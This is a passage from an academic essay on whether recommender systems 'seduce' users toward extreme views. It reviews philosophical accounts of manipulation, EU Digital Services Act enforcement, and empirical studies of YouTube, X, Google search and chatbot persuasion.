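Other philosophers have tried to say what is wrong with such a system if nobody intends the harm. Tollon (2021), in *Designed to Seduce*, rejects the idea that technology is neutral and that only its users bring values to it. Tollon then borrows the concept of an affordance from ecological psychology, meaning an action that a thing makes possible for someone, as a chair makes sitting possible. Technologies also invite some actions more than others, and over time this can affect what people value. Tollon applies this concept to the 2020 YouTube study, and it suits autoplay well, since viewers can keep watching without effort but have to decide to stop. However, Winner had already argued that designs can have political effects, and neither argument establishes who at the company should answer for those effects.

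Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, asks whether the influence is manipulation. He defines a manipulator as someone who tries to get a person to do something without caring whether the method shows that person a reason to do it. By this definition, a mother who promises her son chocolate if he goes to bed is manipulating him, and so is a school that displays healthy food more cleverly in its cafeteria. Manipulation doesn't require lying, and the result may be good for the child.

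Klenk then argues that software built to maximize engagement fits the definition, because it is designed to get clicks rather than to show people why they should click. It will present reasons if they produce more clicks, but only as a means to that end.

This definition seems too strict, because it would count an honest salesman as a manipulator if he gave good reasons only because they sell. It is also morally neutral by design. It covers both the cafeteria and a playlist of far-right videos, so we need a further argument for stopping only the playlist.

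The first account requires software to have something like aims. Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, avoids this requirement by starting from the person being influenced. On this account, a person's behavior is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago, who tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful, were a cyborg, Othello's belief would be just as manipulated, whatever went on inside Iago. But the injustice must be essential to the explanation. A hostage who finds a piano in the cellar and comes to love playing it has suffered an injustice, but her love of the piano is not manipulated.

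On Klenk's account, there can be a victim of manipulation without a manipulator, which is what bottom-up seduction seems to need. But this means we can conclude that a user was wronged without learning who has to put it right. Recommending a legal video to someone who may like it is also not obviously an injustice. And if a user would have come to the same views anyway, the recommendation does not explain those views in the way Klenk requires.

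Recent work on recommenders often takes the risk for granted. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) lists eroding autonomy and manipulating behavior among the core ethical risks of recommenders. *Recommended Selves* (2026), which cites the seduction paper, argues that recommenders can help people be their authentic selves as well as hinder them. That is a useful corrective, because "I know what you're thinking" is sometimes true and welcome. For example, a teenager in a small town may discover through a recommendation that other people share her interests.

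### Who decides what is harmful

The review team in the 2018 proposal would need a standard for telling harmful attractors from harmless ones, and the paper's examples give conservatives some reason to worry about what it would be. Both sites the paper criticizes for their menus and tags are right-wing, and the authors do not look for a left-wing site with a loaded tag. They do discuss Al Qaeda and the Islamic State, so they are not concerned only with right-wing extremism, but they do not use those cases in the argument about menus.

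Anticipating objections, Alfano, Carter and Cheong say that their remedies "presuppose normative standards". Some of these standards concern knowledge, such as the principle that a crowd is wise only if its members draw on independent sources. Others concern what people need to know to act rationally or govern themselves democratically.

The first kind of standard helps, because a team could check whether a group of sites repeat one another without asking which party they support. But the team would also look for content "liable to lead to self-radicalization", a term the authors apply even to Trump voters. A team that used the term so broadly could bury a news story because it might persuade people to vote for the candidate who won the election. I think the proposal is defensible only if the term is limited to something like violence and incitement to it.

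### The Digital Services Act

In 2022 the EU adopted much of what the authors had asked for, though in a separate law, the Digital Services Act, rather than in the GDPR. Online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, and give approved researchers access to data.

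The option without profiling is weaker than it sounds, because users have to choose it and the authors stress how rarely people change a default. It also still allows suggestions based on what is popular, which may be how "alt" turned into "alt right".

The duties to assess and reduce risk go further. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks from the design of their systems, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The risks include harm to civic discourse and public security, which could cover radicalization.

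This deals with the problem of fault because the company has the duty as operator of the system, so regulators need not find anyone who intended a particular recommendation. The yearly assessments also create a record of what the company knew. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission noted that the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Having described the risk four times, Meta would find it hard to claim it didn't know. The law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, for negligence as well as intent.

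*Beyond possessive agency* argues that EU and British laws wrongly treat agency as something individuals possess, whereas on YouTube and TikTok it arises between users and algorithms. The paper also criticizes these laws for treating platforms as neutral tools, but that criticism hardly fits Article 34, which treats design as a possible cause of harm. Even if agency is shared in this way, a regulator still needs a specific person or company to fine.

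On 6 November 2026, the European Commission objected to the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's feed, in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. They also said TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but had not analyzed them properly.

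Regulators have also targeted autoplay. Isola notes that it was among the features in the Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design in February. It was also part of a July case against Instagram and Facebook, which MediaPost reported in *EU Commission* (2026).

The November findings are not final, and TikTok can still contest them. They concern videos about sadness, isolation and body image, not political extremism. The feedback loop is much like the one Alfano, Carter and Cheong described, but a case about radicalization would need its own evidence of harm.

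The law mostly does not cover top-down seduction. The Act's rules for platforms apply to services that distribute what their users post, not to a news site's own articles, menus and tags. Breitbart could therefore use its "Black Crime" tag without breaching them. This is probably for the best, because a regulator that could fine a newspaper for how it sorts the news would be more dangerous than the tag.

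## What studies of recommendations and users have found since 2019

### A crawl of YouTube

Alfano and Carter were among the first to test the account. With Amir Ebrahimi Fard, Peter Clutton and Colin Klein, they used a program to follow YouTube's recommendations in August and September 2019 and see whether they led from innocent-looking topics to conspiracy theories. Alfano and colleagues had in mind Buckey Wolfe, who killed his brother with a sword that January because he thought his brother was a lizard. A citizen journalist who reviewed the videos Wolfe had liked found that his interests had moved over a few years from music and martial arts to far-right politics and then to conspiracy theories.

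The program started from six topics, with five search terms for each. It took the top five search results for a term, then the top five recommendations from each of those videos, and so on until it was five levels deep. That makes 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 videos per term, many of them duplicates. The team then used PageRank to pick the 100 most-recommended videos for each topic, and three people rated each video. A video got a 1 if it had no conspiratorial content, a 2 if it claimed that powerful forces influence its subject or try to, and a 3 if it also claimed that these forces systematically distort the evidence. The raters agreed moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.445 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

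| Topic | Predicted place | Share rated 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gurus (such as Jordan Peterson) | joint 1st | 47.5% |
| Natural foods | 3rd | 11.5% |
| Firearms | joint 1st | 9.6% |
| Fitness | 5th | 7.2% |
| Martial arts | 4th | 3.4% |
| Tiny houses | 6th | 3.0% |

Alfano and colleagues registered their predicted ranking in advance and consider it "largely borne out", which is generous. They expected firearms to tie with gurus, but the share for gurus was about five times as high. Natural foods and firearms differ by about two percentage points, and martial arts and tiny houses by less than one. The clear result is that guru videos were far more conspiratorial than the rest, but someone who searches for Ben Shapiro, a political commentator and another of the gurus, is hardly starting from an innocent topic. A rating of 2 is also broad enough that a sober report on lobbying by the sugar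 industry could earn one.

The paper says that the "rabbit hole" effect was especially pronounced for gurus, because they supplied almost all of the top videos at the deepest level. But they did so at every rating, including among videos with no conspiratorial content, so this does not show that the videos became more extreme along the way. Videos rated 3 came from several topics at the first level, which consists of search results, but from only one topic at the deeper levels.

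The crawl tests only the first step of seduction, in which the software makes a suggestion. Its account had no history, so YouTube could personalize suggestions only from the program's searches and its apparent location in St. Louis. Alfano and colleagues also had no neutral baseline, so they could not tell whether YouTube promoted more conspiracy theories than another system would have. They call their result a how-possibly explanation, which shows how something could happen but not whether or how often it does. They concede that people who already believe in conspiracies may just be filling in the details on YouTube.

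### Who watches extremist videos

Records of what people actually watched are less alarming. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used the browsing histories of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They grouped people who watched political news by what they mostly watched. The far-right group made up about 0.05% of users. Its share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30% over the four years, while the group shrank slightly after 2016.

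In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. If recommendations were pulling people to the far right, these videos should have become more common as a session went on. They were also rarer in longer sessions than in shorter ones. About 36% of far-right views came directly after another YouTube video, so the videos recommended next to it could explain at most about that share. Another 41% came from other websites. Members of the far-right group were also three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right sites elsewhere.

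A slow change over months would not show up within a session, but the monthly data do not suggest a one-way shift either. Most people stayed in the same group from one month to the next. About 4% of the right-wing group moved to the far right in a given month, compared with 1% of the center, and people switched from right to left more often than from left to right.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) offers better evidence that some people move toward more extreme channels. People who had commented on milder "alt-lite" channels were more likely to comment later on alt-right ones. But comments do not show what led someone to a video, and the study found no direct recommendations from mainstream media channels to alt-right ones.

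Browsing histories record what people clicked on but not what YouTube offered them. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to save the recommendations on each page. They followed 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. About 85% of the views of these videos came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel.

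These viewers tended to have hostile views already. Most participants had answered questions about sexism and racial resentment in 2018, two years earlier. In the researchers' model, someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch extremist channels for about five seconds a week, and someone with the highest for 51 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that YouTube turns ordinary people into extremists, unless it did so before 2018. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most susceptible people may have been radicalized earlier.

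They also counted rabbit holes, meaning cases where someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel and did not subscribe to any channel of that kind. This happened to 3.0% of participants and made up 0.01% of video visits. For 1.0% of participants, the recommendation led to an extremist channel.

The definition excludes the steps a viewer takes after she subscribes, which is when the 2018 paper suggests she gets stuck. On extremist videos, 41% of recommendations led to more extremist videos, but such recommendations were very rare on mainstream videos. This pattern suggests that recommendations seldom lead viewers from mainstream to extremist videos, but may keep them watching extremist videos once they start.

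### What a watch history does

The 2019 crawl could not test personalization, but later researchers gave their bots viewing histories. In *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2023) created 20 Google accounts in May 2021 and used each to watch 15 videos. Five accounts watched random videos with no conspiracy content, and five watched random conspiracy videos. The other ten started with conspiracy videos, then watched whichever of YouTube's suggestions was most likely to be a conspiracy video. After every video, the researchers used a classifier to count the conspiracy videos among the top 20 homepage recommendations.

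Four to six conspiracy videos were enough to make a lasting difference to an account's recommendations. Over the whole run, accounts that watched random conspiracy videos got 3.8 times as many conspiracy recommendations as the baseline accounts, compared with 4.8 times for accounts that chose from the list beside the current video and 6.3 times for those that chose from the homepage. With five accounts per group, only the difference between 3.8 and 6.3 was statistically significant. The researchers then had the same accounts watch 15 ordinary videos. In most cases, their homepages still had more conspiracy videos than the baseline afterward.

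This is the best evidence here that YouTube's software can infer an interest from someone's history and offer more of the same, as bottom-up seduction requires. But the bots' histories showed no other interests that could have made the inference harder, and the bots were set to seek out conspiracies at every step.

A larger experiment seems to contradict it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, based their bots on 125 real people, many of them heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos the person had watched. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had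 chosen, and the difference was largest for people who watched the most far-right content.

The way the bots chose videos explains how both results can be true. A recommender can moderate what a passive viewer sees and still give a determined viewer as much as he wants. This is a problem for the 2018 paper's concern about a "largely passive consumer", because the evidence suggests that a passive consumer of far-right videos would drift back toward the center.

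The experiments disagree less than they seem to about how long a viewing history affects recommendations. When a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations all but disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, which Schellingerhout and colleagues studied, and that experiment stopped after 15 videos. The homepage also took longer to change after 120 far-right videos than after 30, while the sidebar did not. A longer history can therefore slow changes to the homepage, as the idea of an attractor requires, but experiments with bots cannot show whether it also makes people slower to move away from far-right videos.

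The larger experiment has a deeper problem as a test of seduction. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take the partisanship of what a person watched, subtract that of what a rule-following bot watched, and call the remainder the person's preference. But on the seduction account, a recommender can help create a preference that the user then takes for her own. If someone's taste for far-right videos came partly from earlier recommendations, Hosseinmardi and colleagues would still attribute it entirely to the person, and not to YouTube.

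*Consensus or conflict*, a review of research on recommenders and polarization, concludes that the evidence better fits recommenders narrowing what users see than enclosing them completely. This effect is much weaker than the one Alfano, Carter and Cheong described when they wrote that escaping these attractors takes a great deal of luck.

### Did YouTube fix the problem?

YouTube announced changes to its recommendations in 2019 and later said the changes had halved the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" through recommendations. According to Schellingerhout and colleagues, an audit by Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid largely confirmed that YouTube had cut back on conspiracy videos, though these videos still tended to lead to more conspiracy videos.

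The changes may well explain why Chen and colleagues found so few rabbit holes in 2020, but they cannot explain the whole pattern. The browsing histories from 2016 to 2019 come mostly from before the changes and show no drift toward the extreme, while the 15 accounts whose homepages filled up with conspiracy videos date from two years after them. The findings probably depend more on whether a study follows viewers who are looking for extreme material than on the changes. YouTube may still have recommended such videos heavily before 2019 to people who mostly ignored them, but nobody can check this now.

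More recent recommendations also look fairly harmless for users who show no interest in politics. For *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism online, set up three accounts as American men of about 30. One liked cryptocurrency, one the video game Minecraft and one male stand-up comedians. Each account watched at least 150 videos on its topic several times over, and a program then recorded its homepage every 15 minutes for two weeks. Roughly half to two-thirds of the recommendations matched the account's interest. Between 3% and 8% were news and politics, from both left and right, and the institute did not find a significant amount of extremist material.

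The accounts do not seem to have clicked on anything during those two weeks, so no feedback loop could start. In 2022, by contrast, ISD used accounts posing as Australian boys and young men and trained them on videos by right-wing figures. YouTube showed all of the accounts, including two control accounts, recommended content that led to misogynist "manosphere" creators.

### From watching to believing

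Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured whether recommendations changed people's opinions, which none of the studies above did. Their paper, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to look like YouTube.

In three of the experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of four recommendations. Some people always got balanced lists, with two videos from each side, while others got slanted lists, with three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and one that did not. Compared with the balanced lists, the slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives.

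Opinions hardly moved. The slanted lists had a significant effect on policy views in only two cases, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, people could not choose their videos, and it made no detectable difference whether the videos became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The starting video did affect moderates somewhat, so the experiments could detect persuasion.

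These experiments are the most direct test so far of whether people come to accept what a recommender offers, and they are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was radicalizing viewers in general. They provide much less evidence about rare cases. If one viewer in a thousand moved halfway across the scale, the average would change by 0.0005, but the experiments could reliably detect only changes of about 0.02 or more. Sessions also averaged only 23 minutes, and the researchers avoided subjects like white nationalism for ethical reasons.

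The experiments also left out the feature that distinguishes seduction from ordinary persuasion, that people take recommendations as a statement about what they already think. Participants had little reason to do this because the recommendations did not depend on their own histories.

### Feeds that leave a mark

Social media feeds provide the best evidence that an early push can last. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the engagement-based ranking on Twitter (now X) with chronological order. The engagement-based ranking showed people tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that TikTok's recommendations to bots skewed Republican.

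In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. The changes affected how people felt about the opposing party, and seeing more of these posts made them sadder and angrier right away.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a longer experiment in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among these, people who switched to the algorithm became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of political opinions. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely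 to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. For people who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on their opinions.

The researchers have a good explanation for this asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts after it was switched off. This is the kind of path dependence the 2018 paper describes. Experiments that only switch an algorithm off, as a large study of Facebook and Instagram did in 2020, can therefore miss an effect that has already happened.

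This result is far from radicalization. The algorithm did not significantly change people's party identification or make them more hostile to the other party, and caring more about inflation and immigration is not extremism. X's algorithm also promoted conservative posts in general, which is different from inferring what each user thinks. The change in views about the investigations into Trump seems to have been concentrated among his more loyal supporters, who were moving further in a direction they already favored, and this suggests something closer to seduction.

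### Search engines and chatbots

The 2018 paper's argument about search covers both suggested questions and ranked answers. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) studied the ranked answers in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved more than 330,000 pages of Google results they saw during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The researchers scored news sites from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans).

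| Difference between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the results they saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they clicked on in the results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups much the same news, but they differed more in what they chose to read. The small differences in results depended partly on what people had typed. This is evidence against the idea that personalized ranking traps users in their own views, but it makes the wording of queries more important. Robertson and colleagues did not test how far autocomplete had shaped those queries, so the more distinctive half of the 2018 paper's argument about search remains untested.

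A chatbot can both suggest what to ask next and answer the question. It can also tell a user in plain words what she seems to think, which a list of videos cannot do. Research on chatbots so far has mostly tested how well they argue.

Open argument can have large effects, but they fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI moved people's attitudes by an average of 12.9 percentage points in two of the experiments. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, 1.9 points remained. For human persuaders, the effect was 7.3 points at first and 0.4 at the follow-up.

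Arguing against someone's belief is nearly the opposite of seduction, though, because a seducer claims to be voicing what the person already thinks. A closer test would be to have a chatbot tell people that they already hold a somewhat more extreme view than they do, as the experimenters at Lund did with altered forms, and then check whether they still hold the more extreme view weeks later.
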